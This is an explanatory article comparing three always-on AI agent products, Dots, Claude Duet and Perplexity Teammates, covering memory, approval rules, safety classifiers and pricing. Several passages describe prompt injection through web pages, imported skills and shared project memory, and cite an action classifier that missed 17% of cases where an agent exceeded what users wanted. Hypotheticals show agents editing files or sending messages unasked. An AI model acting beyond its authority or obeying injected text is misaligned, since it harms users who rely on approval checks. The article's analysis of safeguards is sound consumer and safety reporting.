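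Those advantages depend on someone managing the identities. Riley reported that Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that customers can manage specialist dots through Agent 365, Microsoft's system for governing and securing agents. Without that management, a company would have a growing number of agents with passwords and no routine for revoking those passwords.

Specialist dots also resemble the workspace agents that OpenAI introduced in April, since a team can rely on either for recurring work. But the customer in a specialist pilot defines a responsibility, much as it would when hiring someone, whereas the builder of a workspace agent describes the steps of a workflow. This difference probably explains why OpenAI sends engineers. A builder can test a workflow step by step, but "process our invoices" includes duplicate bills, disputed amounts and suppliers who change their bank details,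 and the company has to decide beforehand which of these the dot may handle.

### From the office to the household

OpenAI changed its description of Dots over the following two months. At launch, *Introducing dots* called them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Its summary mentioned complex projects and everyday tasks, which could include household work. But the examples in the press were mostly about bugs, designs and invoices, and the specialist dots were only for companies.

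On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to many more subscribers, calling them "proactive personal assistants" and emphasizing everyday life over work. In its examples, a dot notices an unexpected rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal, or watches several websites for apartments within the user's budget. Another builds a website and a launch video for a side business, then keeps looking for customers.

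The new examples bring Dots closer to Muse, Meta's agent for errands and personal goals. Keverenge and TechSpot had compared Dots to Muse from the start. Personal use also changes who reviews the work. An office may have an administrator who limits the plugins and a colleague who notices a strange email, but at home the person who set up the dot is usually the only one checking it.

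## October 2026: Anthropic previews Claude Duet

Anthropic aimed Claude Duet at work from the start. On October 21, 2026, three weeks after OpenAI announced Dots, it opened a research preview to subscribers on a waitlist. Anthropic says Duet is meant for people with demanding jobs or small businesses who can't keep up with everything they have to do, which fits the furniture workshop's owner. The press treated it as a reply to earlier launches, as in Bonifacic's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* (2026). The Chinese technology site DoNews wrote in *Claude推出主动型Agent Duet，满脑子还是上班* that Muse helps with shopping, tickets and forms, while Duet's main functions all concern work.

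### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic designed Duet around Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22. Opus 5.5 matched the larger Claude Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's release notes, though Opus 5.5 wasn't the company's most powerful model at the time. It is also cheaper to run than Opus 5. That matters more for Duet than for a chatbot because Duet checks the user's accounts even when there is nothing to find, and each check counts against the user's plan.

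Users can't switch Duet to another model. According to an October 26 post on the Taiwanese developer forum iT邦幫忙, which summarised Anthropic's help article, Duet decides how much effort each job needs. The workshop's owner therefore can't save allowance by giving routine jobs to a model that uses less of it.

Anthropic promotes Duet mainly for its judgement about what needs the user, what can wait and when to ask first, whereas OpenAI stressed computer use and browsing when it introduced the model behind Dots.

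### The morning brief and the checks after it

Each morning Duet sends a brief on the most important items in the user's connected apps. Anthropic's product page shows a made-up example for a company that runs cafés. In it, a job candidate has another offer that expires at 6 p.m., a customer wants new payment terms on a $410,000 renewal, and 27 delivery orders went out wrong over the weekend. Duet has already prepared the interview invitations, summarised the customer's changes and drafted the refunds, so the owner mostly has decisions left to make.

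For the rest of the day, Duet checks the connected apps every few hours and messages the user only if something needs attention. DoNews reports that Muse does this about every 30 minutes. Anthropic says Duet checks less often because constant checking would use up the plan's allowance much faster.

If Duet checked every four hours, it would make six checks a day, compared with Muse's 48. An email that arrived at a random moment would wait two hours on average and nearly four at worst, compared with an average of 15 minutes with Muse. If the timber merchant wrote at 11:05 to offer the last birch plywood at the old price to whoever replied by 2 p.m., and Duet had checked at 11:00, it would not see the offer until 3:00, an hour after the deadline. Anthropic warns that an urgent message can arrive between checks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive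 Actions* (2026). OpenAI's dots, by contrast, start investigating as soon as someone reports a bug in Slack.

The user can also start work by sending Duet a message. Anthropic's examples range from scheduling a meeting to building a sales forecast, a web app or a dashboard that draws on dozens of tools. Duet uses the same allowance as everything else the subscriber does in Claude, and large jobs use more of it. An owner who asks for a financial model on Monday might have less for the inbox checks on Thursday.

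### One thread and a memory it shares with Claude

Users talk to Duet in a single thread, by text or voice, whether they have a quick question or a project that lasts a week. From the first message, Duet can use the user's memory, skills and connected apps from the Claude app. A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a recurring job, such as laying out the workshop's quotes.

This gives existing Claude users a head start. If the workshop's owner told Claude in September that the merchant had agreed to hold the $62 price, and Claude saved it, Duet could use that in October without the owner repeating it. A dot carries its context between messaging apps, but Duet can also use what Claude has already saved from the user.

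Claude's memory consists of separate entries that it reads and updates during conversations. Anthropic introduced these entries on July 10 to replace a summary that Claude rewrote daily. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the memory settings list the entries by topic, and users can change or remove each one. When the plywood price really does change, the owner can correct that entry without changing the notes on the other suppliers. OpenAI has published less about how to correct a dot.

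By default, Claude leaves sensitive subjects such as health and beliefs out of its memory. Users who are tired of re-explaining a medical condition can turn on "Include sensitive topics in memory". Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* covers how to turn off memory and Claude's ability to search old conversations. These settings control what Claude saves but don't limit what Duet can read, so if an employee emails the workshop about a hospital appointment, Duet can still see the email when it checks the inbox.

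Correcting a memory entry may not remove an old fact, because Duet also draws on the conversation history. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* that Duet carries context between tasks until the user deletes the history or resets the memory. The old plywood price could therefore remain in the thread after the owner has removed it from memory. Since there is only one thread, clearing the history to remove that price might also remove the record of other jobs.

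Similarly, disconnecting an app stops Claude and Duet from reading anything new there but doesn't delete what is already in memory. An owner who disconnects the accounting software after a dispute with the bookkeeper should also check the memory topics for figures from that software.

### A cloud computer that the user can't watch

Duet works on a cloud virtual machine with its own browser. The user describes a job in one message, and Duet chooses the apps and the steps. A task list shows its progress, and the user can add instructions while it works.

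Users can't yet watch the browser or take control of it, whereas the owner of a dot can open its computer at any time. If Duet got stuck on a supplier's order form, the workshop's owner would have to work out the problem from Duet's messages and explain the fix in words, instead of taking a second to click the right box.

The browser runs in its own virtual machine. According to the forum's summary of Anthropic's safety document, the model controls it only through a fixed set of commands, such as opening a page, clicking and typing. Page text and downloaded files reach the machine where the model works, but the website's code and cookies don't, so a malicious page can't run its own code there. The page can still send a prompt injection, which needs only text.

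Duet also identifies itself to the websites it visits. Its requests carry a distinct label, and Anthropic publishes the network addresses they come from. Before the launch, the company asked some large websites whether they wanted to block these requests. Some users will probably find that Duet can't open a site they use every day.

Duet can use a connector instead of the browser for many services. Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, including ones for Gmail, QuickBooks, Docusign and Shopify. OpenAI's figure for dots is more than 4,000 apps, but a plugin isn't an app, so the totals don't show which agent can reach more services.

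A service on Anthropic's list may not work with Duet. The product page displays the Microsoft 365 logo, but the forum post, which draws on the help article, lists Microsoft 365 as unsupported in late October. Claude itself has been able to send email and manage calendars in Microsoft 365 since July, if an administrator allows it, so Anthropic probably hadn't yet brought the connector to Duet. A business that keeps its mail in Outlook would need to check this first, because Duet could include little in a morning brief without access to the inbox.

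### Where users can reach Duet

Duet is available on iOS, Android and claude.ai. Anthropic's staff emphasise the voice option. Boris Cherny, who runs the Claude Code team, told Duet his to-do items while out walking so he wouldn't have to deal with them later at his desk. Chelsea Larsson, who leads the design of model and product behaviour, gave it her list before going out with her children and left the resulting report for the evening. Because both work for the company that sells Duet, their accounts are more useful as examples of its intended use than as evidence of its quality.

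Duet can connect to Slack to read messages and perhaps post some, but users can't talk to it there. The Slack connector's functions are still limited, according to the forum post. Claude Tag is the product for talking to Claude in Slack. Anthropic launched it on June 23 for Team and Enterprise plans, which can't use Duet in the preview.

Dots work in both ways. If one of the workshop's carpenters asks in Slack whether the plywood has been ordered, the owner could bring a dot into that conversation. With Duet, the owner would have to open the Duet app, get the answer and pass it on, or wait for Duet to notice the question at its next check.

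Keeping Duet out of shared channels also helps protect confidential figures. Duet replies to its user in a private thread, so the figures can reach other people only if Duet sends them, and Anthropic has placed several safeguards on sending.

### Passwords and sign-in tokens

The model never receives the user's credentials. When a website requires a password, the user types it into a form in the Claude app. The form encrypts the password with a single-use key that exists only on the browser's machine, then sends it directly to that machine for the browser to enter. For connected apps, the model receives a placeholder instead of the sign-in token, and a service outside the model's machine fills in the real token as each request goes out. Anthropic also plans to let users approve sign-ins from 1Password, a password manager.

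A hidden instruction can't make Duet reveal the workshop's bank password, because Duet doesn't have it. But once the browser has signed in, Duet can act in that account, so an attacker may try to misuse the session instead.

Attackers could also target users with a copy of the password form. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic advises that a genuine request appears only inside Claude, during a sign-in the user started.

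### The check on actions

The classifier that screens Duet's actions comes from Claude Code. It runs separately from the model that does the work, so a web page that misleads Duet doesn't automatically mislead the classifier. OpenAI's auto-review does a similar job for dots but covers only certain actions, while Anthropic says its classifier assesses every action.

Anthropic has published an error rate for the classifier, though not for its use in Duet. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic Says Claude Duet Waits for Your Approval* (2026), an audit written by an AI model, traced the figure to Anthropic's article on Claude Code. The classifier missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In the same article, Anthropic warned developers not to substitute the classifier for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Duet's error rate could be higher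 or lower, since office work is quite different from programming.

If the classifier misses an unwanted payment, the user can still refuse it when Duet asks for approval. The user may not get that chance with a smaller overstep. For example, Duet might tidy the workshop's shared price list when the owner asked only for a comparison, and Anthropic doesn't promise that Duet will ask before changing a spreadsheet.

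### The check on outgoing information

Anthropic trained another classifier to detect sensitive information in each outgoing message and in files that Duet uploads through the browser. The classifier sorts that information by how much harm a leak could do. Duet should never send credentials, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. It may send other private information, such as health and financial details, with the user's explicit consent. An instruction to send the information can count as consent.

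If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval. Anthropic concedes that during the preview the classifier may miss some leaks and block some harmless messages.

The absolute ban will sometimes get in the way of ordinary business. Many invoices include the seller's bank account number so that the customer can pay, and the workshop's owner may have to send those personally. Each supplier's agreed terms would also be valuable to a competitor, but they don't look like an identity number or a medical record. It's hard to predict whether the classifier would recognise them as private, so the owner still needs to read what goes out. In Dots, OpenAI's auto-review checks both actions and information sharing, while Anthropic uses a separate classifier for information.

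### Approval, and the $640 permit

Duet can read, draft and prepare without permission. Before other actions it shows an approval card with the proposed action, its destination and its content, including every recipient. The card sits outside the model, so nothing Duet reads can press the button. The rules, which also apply to work Duet does in the background, come to this:

| What Duet wants to do | What happens |
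|---|---|
| Read, draft or prepare something | It goes ahead |
| Send a potentially sensitive message, sign a document or delete something | The user must approve |
| Make a payment or create an account | The user must approve every time |
| Trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account | Duet refuses, even with approval |

Dots follow a similar rule about outsiders, but Anthropic has also published a list of things that Duet won't do even with permission.

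Anthropic's product page illustrates a payment with the invented café company, which is due to open in Chicago on November 14. Duet has built a 41-item checklist from the company's last two openings. It reports that 33 items are done or on track, that it is watching seven, and that one, the county health permit, needs the owner today. Duet has already filled in the form. The owner sees the $640 fee, a button to approve it and a "Not now" button. After the payment, Duet moves on to the inspection.

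The payment goes through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which Duet has used since its launch. Duet first confirms the purchase with the user. Link then asks for approval and issues a virtual card that works only for that merchant and that amount. The real card number stays private, and a dishonest website couldn't charge $6,400 instead of $640. OpenAI's Wallet protects the card number in a similar way, but it is built into ChatGPT and became available about three weeks after Duet's launch.

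The approval in the illustration expires in eight minutes, even less time than Dispatch allows. Missing it probably means a second request and a short delay for a permit fee, but it could mean losing a purchase that someone else is also trying to make.

In the same scene, after the payment, Duet tells the owner that it has asked the county for an inspection on November 6 or 7. The page shows no approval for that request, although Duet does ask before emailing an investor a few lines later. Early reports, including one by EconoTimes, said that Duet waits for approval before sending a message, while Pogorelec, working from the fuller safety document, wrote of "potentially sensitive messages". If the narrower wording is right, Duet may send routine messages without asking. That is harmless enough when it asks a county office for a date, but if it asked the timber merchant for a delivery date,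 the merchant might take this as a sign that the workshop had accepted the new price.

Anthropic doesn't want Duet to ask so often that users stop reading the requests, and it says it will keep adjusting the balance.

Before the launch, Anthropic tested Duet with ordinary tasks, hidden instructions and attempts to make it exceed its authority. Anthropic also gave an outside security firm the source code and asked the firm to break in. Tests of the cloud browser and the password form were still running in late October, after the first invitations had gone out.

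### Weaknesses that Anthropic admits

Anthropic has warned that Duet can misread an email thread, according to DoNews. The timber merchant might offer $65 in one message, withdraw the offer two replies later and quote both messages in a third. If Duet took $65 as the current price, its draft would still read well. The approval card would show the owner the draft and its recipient, but the owner would have to remember the thread or open it to spot the error.

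Duet can also misjudge how urgent something is. A false alarm wastes a minute of the owner's time. Wrongly deciding that an email can wait is worse, because Duet then sends no message or approval card, and the owner has no reason to look for the email. For the first few weeks, a careful owner would keep reading the inbox and compare it with the morning brief, even though this would use up most of the time Duet is supposed to save.

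Anthropic says Duet is weaker at personal errands, such as booking tickets, because its core abilities were built around work. OpenAI was about to move Dots towards personal tasks, such as internet bills and apartment hunting. Duet's limitation would matter little to the workshop's owner, but someone who wants one agent for both business and household would notice it quickly.

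## November 2026: Perplexity launches Teammates

Perplexity's Teammates lets one subscriber run several always-on agents, each with its own job. The furniture workshop's owner could have one handle purchasing, another answer customers and a third watch competitors' prices. Perplexity launched Teammates as a research preview on November 4, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic previewed Duet. At first it worked only on the web, for individual subscribers to the company's Max plan.

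Sources give different launch dates. *Perplexity Teammates Work Overnight, Costing $200 Monthly* (Cross, 2026) gives November 4, while the changelog collected in Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026) gives November 6. The later date can't be right, because *Nova IA da Perplexity assume tarefas contínuas e trabalha com outros agentes* (Mozelli, 2026) covered the launch on the evening of November 5. The changelog entry is a round-up of recent features, including the offline mode for Macs, which came out on October 20.

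### Models from two competitors

A new teammate runs on Claude Opus 5.5 unless the user picks another model, according to Perplexity's documentation as reported by Sugue. Anthropic designed Duet around the same model, so giving the same job to Duet and a default teammate mostly compares what the two companies built around it, such as the memory, tools and rules for when to ask the user.

Cross instead lists the models Computer used at its launch in February, led by Claude Opus 4.6. Perplexity had replaced Opus 4.6 as the default by the spring.

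Teammates relies less on Computer's original idea of giving each task to the most suitable model. Agents that a teammate starts use the teammate's model by default, although the user can assign different models to different tasks.

Perplexity also uses OpenAI's models in its products. Since September, eligible Pro and Max subscribers have been able to use GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, for Computer tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol powers Light, the lowest of Computer's effort settings, and Perplexity's voice mode runs on another OpenAI model.

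This gives users a choice that Duet's users don't have. If another company's model were better at reading invoices, the workshop's owner could switch the purchasing teammate to it. But Perplexity depends on companies that sell competing agents, which can change their prices or terms. Access to GPT-6 Astra in Computer already varies with a subscriber's plan and "data-retention eligibility".

### A role, a brief and rules for asking

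Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*, an article in India's Free Press Journal, that the user can give each teammate a role, a standing brief and rules for when to involve the user. For the workshop, the role might be purchasing. The brief could be to keep at least 150 sheets of birch plywood in stock, and the rules could require the teammate to ask before accepting a price or placing an order. That brief would cover the timber merchant's email about dropping birch plywood.

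Automations, which Perplexity added to Computer in early October, start the work. In one of the company's examples, which would suit the workshop, a supplier emails about a delay, and Computer identifies the affected orders and drafts a recovery plan. But the user has to anticipate delays. A teammate responsible for purchasing should also respond when a supplier closes or doubles its minimum order, as long as the user has told it to monitor the inbox where the news arrives.

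Perplexity suggests three jobs for a teammate in its changelog. It can check email and the calendar every morning, then send draft replies and notes for the day's meetings, much like Duet's morning brief. It can track two competitors, report anything important immediately and save the rest for a weekly summary. Or it can draft an answer to every new support email, using the company's policies and order history.

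Like Computer, a teammate splits a larger goal among extra agents that work in parallel. Each extra agent has its own computer, and the teammate collects and checks the results after the agents finish. Unlike teammates, the extra agents exist only for their tasks.

Suppose the workshop needs a new plywood supplier. Three agents could each get a quote from a different merchant's website while a fourth uses the order book to estimate how many sheets the workshop will need by summer. The recommendation depends on all four results. If each task takes 20 minutes, the owner gets an answer in a little over 20 minutes instead of 80, but all four agents use credits. The teammate returns a report for review and can then keep checking the merchants' prices and update the report.

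### What a teammate remembers

Teammates use the projects, skills and memory that the subscriber already has in Computer. Together with the teammate's own thread, these keep different things:

| Where | What it keeps | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | The continuing conversation between the user and one teammate | That teammate |
| Project | Files, instructions and context for a shared piece of work | All the teammates in the project |
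| Brain, the project's memory | Findings and decisions from the project's conversations and files | Later Computer tasks in the project |
| Skills | Reusable instructions for recurring jobs | Any of the user's teammates |
| Computer's memory | The user's preferences | Any of the user's teammates |

Brain updates once a day, so if the owner accepts a price of $65 a sheet at 10 a.m., a teammate that prices customers' orders might use the old price of $62 for the rest of the day. Teammates can message each other when new information arrives, which would prevent this if the purchasing teammate identified that the other one needed the new price.

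Brain is free in every project and nobody has to write its notes, but nobody necessarily checks them either. If one teammate misreads a quote and saves the wrong figure in a project file, the others may start from that figure the next day. With Duet, a prompt injection that reaches memory can affect one agent, but in a shared Teammates project it could affect several.

A teammate's single thread could run for months. Perplexity reported in its November 6 changelog that Computer now summarises long conversations in the background, which cut the pauses caused by summarising by 94% and the credits used per turn by 7%. The user can't tell which messages the agent still has in full. To avoid a loss like Summer Yue's, the workshop's owner should put "ask before ordering" in the teammate's rules, not just in the chat.

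Cross reports that Perplexity trains its models on Max subscribers' queries unless they opt out, and that it keeps deleted conversations for 30 days. An owner whose suppliers expect their terms to stay confidential should opt out of training before giving a teammate the price list.

### A desktop for each teammate

Teammates run in the cloud. According to Cross, each teammate has an isolated virtual machine and keeps working after the user closes the browser tab. Sugue likewise reports that each one has its own computer, with a desktop and browser. Kanchwala describes Computer, the system Teammates are built on, as deploying agents on a user's device, but that is true only of some versions, which Perplexity lists separately from Teammates.

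The browser lets a teammate use websites that have no connector, such as a small merchant's order form. The owner can also take over the desktop, correct a postcode that the form rejects and hand the job back, which Duet's users cannot do.

Each teammate has its own browser session and cookies, so signing the purchasing teammate in to a merchant's website doesn't sign in the teammate that watches competitors. Perplexity encrypts saved credentials and enters them securely.

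Connected apps are less separate, because teammates take their plugins and permissions from the user. The teammate that watches competitors reads web pages written by outsiders, which could contain prompt injections, and it doesn't need the workshop's inbox. Project settings, which cover connectors, also apply to teammates, so the owner may be able to block its access to the inbox by giving it its own project. It would be worth testing this by asking the teammate for the subject of the latest email.

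A plugin can install several connectors and skills in one step. The user can ask for a service in the chat, approve the permissions it requests and tell the teammate what to monitor. Perplexity also lets users import plugins from public pages on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agent will follow the instructions in an imported skill, so the owner should read them first.

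### Slack, and whose access a teammate uses

The user talks to each teammate in its own thread in Perplexity's sidebar. If the user shares the thread, other people can read it but not write in it. To work with a teammate, they need to be in a Slack channel it monitors.

A teammate can also contact colleagues directly in Slack. Before ordering 140 sheets of plywood, the purchasing teammate could ask the carpenter in charge of the largest job whether it is still going ahead, and reduce the order if the customer has cancelled. An agent that talks only to its owner would have to rely on the owner for this information, and the owner might not have it.

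Until the iOS version of Teammates arrived, early users who were away from their desks could probably reach a teammate most easily by sending it a Slack message from their phones. Begeek's *Perplexity veut vous offrir une équipe de collaborateurs IA avec « Teammates »* (2026) listed Teammates as available on iOS, but on November 13 Levytam (2026), in *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates' AI Agents for Ongoing Projects*, still described the iOS version as coming soon.

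In Slack, a teammate gets its access from its owner's plugin, so it could reveal confidential figures there, as a dot could. An apprentice who can't open the workshop's accounts might ask the purchasing teammate how much the workshop owes the timber merchant. Keeping the accounts out of that teammate's project would be safer than relying on it to refuse.

Neither Sugue nor Kanchwala reports whose name appears on the teammate's messages, which also matters. If the teammate writes under the owner's name, a carpenter who reads "use the cheaper plywood for this one" will take it as the owner's decision. This confusion doesn't arise with OpenAI's specialist dots, because each has its own identity.

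### When a teammate asks

The user approves a plugin's permissions when connecting it. After that, the rules in the teammate's brief determine when the teammate should ask. Automations can also pause for review before "consequential actions". The user can redirect the teammate while it works, or stop it by taking over its desktop. When it finishes, the teammate presents its work for the user to check.

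In the support-email example, Perplexity's suggested instruction ends with "Check with me before any refund." This is a good rule for refunds, but it may not cover promises. If the owner later let the teammate send routine replies without approval, it could tell a customer that the workshop always replaces scratched tables. The customer would then expect a new table, even though no refund was involved. A better rule would require approval for any commitment that costs money.

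Anthropic relies more on fixed rules for Duet. Rules that the user writes fit a particular job more closely, but they protect only against problems the user thought of, and the model has to interpret them. If the purchasing teammate must never pay an invoice, the owner shouldn't connect it to the bank.

### The on-call engineer

One of Perplexity's sample jobs for a teammate is on-call engineer, the person who responds when a company's software fails outside working hours. Kanchwala reports that the teammate investigates alerts and opens requests for a fix. According to Sugue, Perplexity describes it investigating across Datadog (which monitors software), Linear (which tracks bugs and other tasks) and GitHub.

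Suppose a small company runs the workshop's online shop. At 3:10 on a Sunday morning, Datadog raises an alert because one checkout in ten is failing.

The teammate was monitoring Datadog, so the alert starts it and nobody has to wake up yet. Its brief covers which parts of the shop matter most, and the project's memory may include notes on earlier failures.

**It divides the investigation.** One agent reads the error logs, another goes through recent code changes on GitHub, and a third searches Linear for similar bugs. They can all work at once because none needs the others' results.

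**It looks for the cause.** The failures began at 3:02. The company had released a new version of the shop at 2:55, and a database backup had started at 3:00. The backup started closer to the failures, but that doesn't prove it caused them. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) calls AI superhuman at going through logs but says it still struggles to tell causes from coincidences. The teammate can check by running the failed orders through both the old and new versions on its own computer. If only the new version crashes, and only when the delivery address is blank, the backup probably isn't the cause.

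**It asks for help if it gets stuck.** Cross gives two examples of when the teammate should involve a person: when a proposed fix needs approval, and when it can't isolate the problem within 15 minutes. In this case, the second rule would wake an engineer at 3:25. The right limit depends on how much harm the failure would do, so 15 minutes is reasonable for a furniture shop on a Sunday night but far too long for a hospital's systems.

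**It proposes a fix.** The teammate opens a pull request, a suggested code change that someone can review before adding it to the program. The simplest change would skip the delivery calculation when there is no address, and checkouts would work again. But if the new version was deleting addresses that customers had entered, the shop would now be accepting orders it couldn't deliver.

Darin Pope, co-host of the podcast DevOps Paradox, raised a similar concern in its *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), that an agent that finds a crash caused by a missing value might just add a check for it. Pope describes five levels of automation: alerting a person, restarting or rolling back after a familiar failure, finding a probable cause, proposing a fix for approval, and releasing the fix with no one involved. Perplexity's example is on the fourth level. Pope doubts the fifth will be possible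 for the next few years.

**An engineer reviews it.** The engineer should ask why the addresses were blank, and might restore the previous version until morning instead of accepting the fix. The company can also set GitHub to require a person's approval before anyone merges a change. That rule would apply even if the teammate didn't follow its brief. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if the teammate opened this one through the on-call engineer's account, a second engineer would have to approve it.

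Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the software company OneUptime, told the podcast that he would let an AI agent take the on-call shift now, though he wouldn't have six months earlier. In his set-up, the agent also waits for a person to approve its fix. But according to the podcast's notes, the team's 22 engineers release half a million lines of code a week, nearly 23,000 each, and read almost none of it. Engineers who no longer read the code will find it harder to judge a fix at 3:30 in the morning.

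After the fix, the teammate can keep monitoring the shop. By breakfast, it might detect that checkouts are working but eleven orders have no address, and the engineer would then return to the underlying problem.

### Are Dots, Duet and Teammates rivals?

The press presented Teammates as a competitor to Dots and Duet. Kanchwala put the three "in the same race", and Mozelli's article also described Teammates as competing with products from OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison makes sense for someone choosing an agent to handle email and research, because all three can do that work in much the same way.

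It is misleading about how people would use them at work. Duet is one assistant for one person, while Teammates is a group of agents with separate roles that colleagues can work with in Slack. The workshop's owner would ask Duet for help with their own workload, but could ask a teammate to take over purchasing. Personal dots are in between, since they can join a team's Slack conversation but each user apparently has only one. OpenAI's specialist dots are closer to Teammates, although a Max subscriber can create a teammate without help from the company's engineers.

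Kanchwala's comparison includes Anthropic's warnings that Duet can misjudge urgency and is less suited to personal errands, but describes Teammates only through Perplexity's claims, so a reader could conclude that Teammates doesn't have these weaknesses. A default teammate uses the same model as Duet, so it may well misjudge urgency too. Kanchwala names GPT-6 Astra as the model behind Dots but doesn't mention that Teammates uses Claude.

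Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, expects organisations eventually to have hundreds of teammates for each person, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast. Fortune (2026) had already quoted him in February as saying that Computer made him feel he had "a swarm of agents" working for him.

To run hundreds of agents, a person would have to supervise each one much less than in Perplexity's own examples. If someone had 200 teammates and each asked one question a day that took two minutes to answer, answering them all would take six hours and 40 minutes. Teammates would have to settle most questions among themselves. Begeek reports that they can already supervise one another, but by default they all use Opus 5.5, so a teammate checking another's work may make the same mistake. Using a different company's model to check the work could help, and Perplexity already lets users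 do that.

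## Prices and access up to December 2026

OpenAI opened Dots to many more people in the nine weeks after the product's launch. By mid-November, Anthropic and Perplexity had announced nothing comparable for Duet or Teammates. In early December, a dot cost as little as $20 a month, while Teammates required a $200 plan.

### Who can use Dots

At the launch on September 29, creating a dot required a ChatGPT Pro subscription or a Premium seat on ChatGPT Business. OpenAI also restricted it to certain markets, all outside the European Union according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Enterprise customers started with a preview for administrators.

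Dent's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing dots on the cheaper Plus plan by November 20. On December 2, OpenAI announced dots for Plus subscribers worldwide and for Standard seats on Business, and extended access to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. According to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), the Plus rollout is gradual, users must be at least 18, and the Free and Go plans don't include a dot.

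OpenAI also described dots as on by default for Enterprise in that announcement, but the change had probably taken effect two weeks earlier. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Turn On by Default November 18 for Enterprise and Edu* (2026) gave the date as November 18 and included Edu, the plan for schools and universities. OpenAI had planned to start charging Enterprise customers for dots the same day, but postponed billing to January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026). A company that keeps the default has until January 13 to find out whether its staff use dots enough to justify paying for them.

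Some features still depend on the plan and the country. Texting a dot by iMessage or RCS is still limited to eligible Pro subscribers. Wallet, first offered to Pro subscribers, now also works on Plus, but only in the United States, as らぼまる's *Dots、ChatGPT Plusで世界中で利用可能に EEA・UK・スイスにも* (2026) notes. A Plus subscriber in London can have a dot compare prices but can't pay through Wallet. Users can now also talk to a dot through Apple CarPlay.

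### How Dots reached the $20 plan

A month before the expansion, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called dots "compute-heavy" and said that bringing them to more people would take a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI says it has since made one, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch. In November OpenAI began sending some of their tasks to models that need less computing power, first GPT-6.1 Terra and later the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. That figure comes from LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of jobs such as booking classes and ordering groceries, so the saving on office work could differ.

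Plus costs a fifth as much as the cheapest Pro plan. If every task moved to the cheaper model, the cost of running them would fall to a seventh, which would more than offset the lower price. But if tasks accounting for half the cost stayed on GPT-6 Astra, the total would fall by only about 43%. The $20 price therefore depends on how many tasks the cheaper models can handle, or on Plus subscribers using their dots less than Pro subscribers do.

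OpenAI is also under financial pressure, so today's limits may not last. Forlini cites a report in The Information that the company expects to burn $45 billion this year, more than it had planned.

### Who can use Duet and Teammates

Anthropic opened a preview of Duet to a waitlist on October 21, "starting with US Pro and Max subscribers". The preview is available on phones and the web, but Team and Enterprise plans don't include it. *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* (Bonifacic, 2026) still described a waitlist on October 31, and Anthropic's release notes list no change to Duet between the launch and November 12. On December 3, Faisal reported that Duet hadn't yet reached consumers in Europe.

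By November 5, Anthropic had changed its subscription plans and was listing Ultra separately from Pro and Max. Its October pages about Duet mention only Pro and Max, so anyone considering Ultra for Duet may want to check that the preview covers it.

Teammates opened on the web to individual Perplexity Max subscribers on November 4. Sugue reported five days later that Pro subscribers couldn't use it and that Enterprise Pro and Enterprise Max didn't include it by default. Sugue mentions no restriction by country. The iOS version still hadn't arrived in mid-November.

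Perplexity sells Max in its phone apps, but anyone who already pays for Pro through the website should upgrade on the website, because Perplexity warns that upgrading in an app creates a separate Max subscription in addition to Pro. On an iPhone, the customer then has to ask Apple to refund the rest of the Pro subscription.

### What the plans cost

These are US prices before tax. They come from different dates, and the Claude prices are the oldest.

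| Plan | Price | Agent | Price as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 a month | Dots | December 2, 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 a month | Dots | October 30, 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business Standard | $25 a seat each month, or $20 with annual billing | Dots | November 26, 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business Premium | $125 a seat each month, or $100 with annual billing | Dots | November 26, 2026 |
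| ChatGPT Enterprise | Set by contract; no extra charge for dots until January 13, 2027 | Dots | December 2, 2026 |
| Claude Pro | $20 a month | Duet, by waitlist in the US | 2023 |
| Claude Max | $100 or $200 a month | Duet, by waitlist in the US | April 2025 |
| Perplexity Max | $200 a month or $2,000 a year | Teammates | August 2026 |

Anthropic set the Claude prices when it introduced each plan. The Max prices are especially doubtful because the newer Ultra plan may have replaced the more expensive version of Max. Cross gave the same $200 monthly price for Perplexity Max in November.

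Prices outside the United States don't always follow the exchange rate. In Japan, Plus costs ¥3,000 a month and Pro starts at ¥16,800, according to Impress Watch's *OpenAI、常時稼働AIエージェント「dots」をChatGPT Plusに開放 機能も強化* (2026). The cheapest Pro plan therefore costs 5.6 times as much as Plus in Japan, compared with five times in the United States.

OpenAI introduced the $500 Pro plan on the day it launched Dots (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). The plan includes the most usage and a faster mode called Ultrafast, but users don't need it to get a dot.

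### Three ways of charging

**OpenAI includes dots in ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Business subscriptions at no extra charge.** It has temporarily raised the usage limits for dots, so someone who tries one in December may have higher limits than will apply later. Tasks started in Codex or ChatGPT Work count against the plan's allowance at the normal rate.

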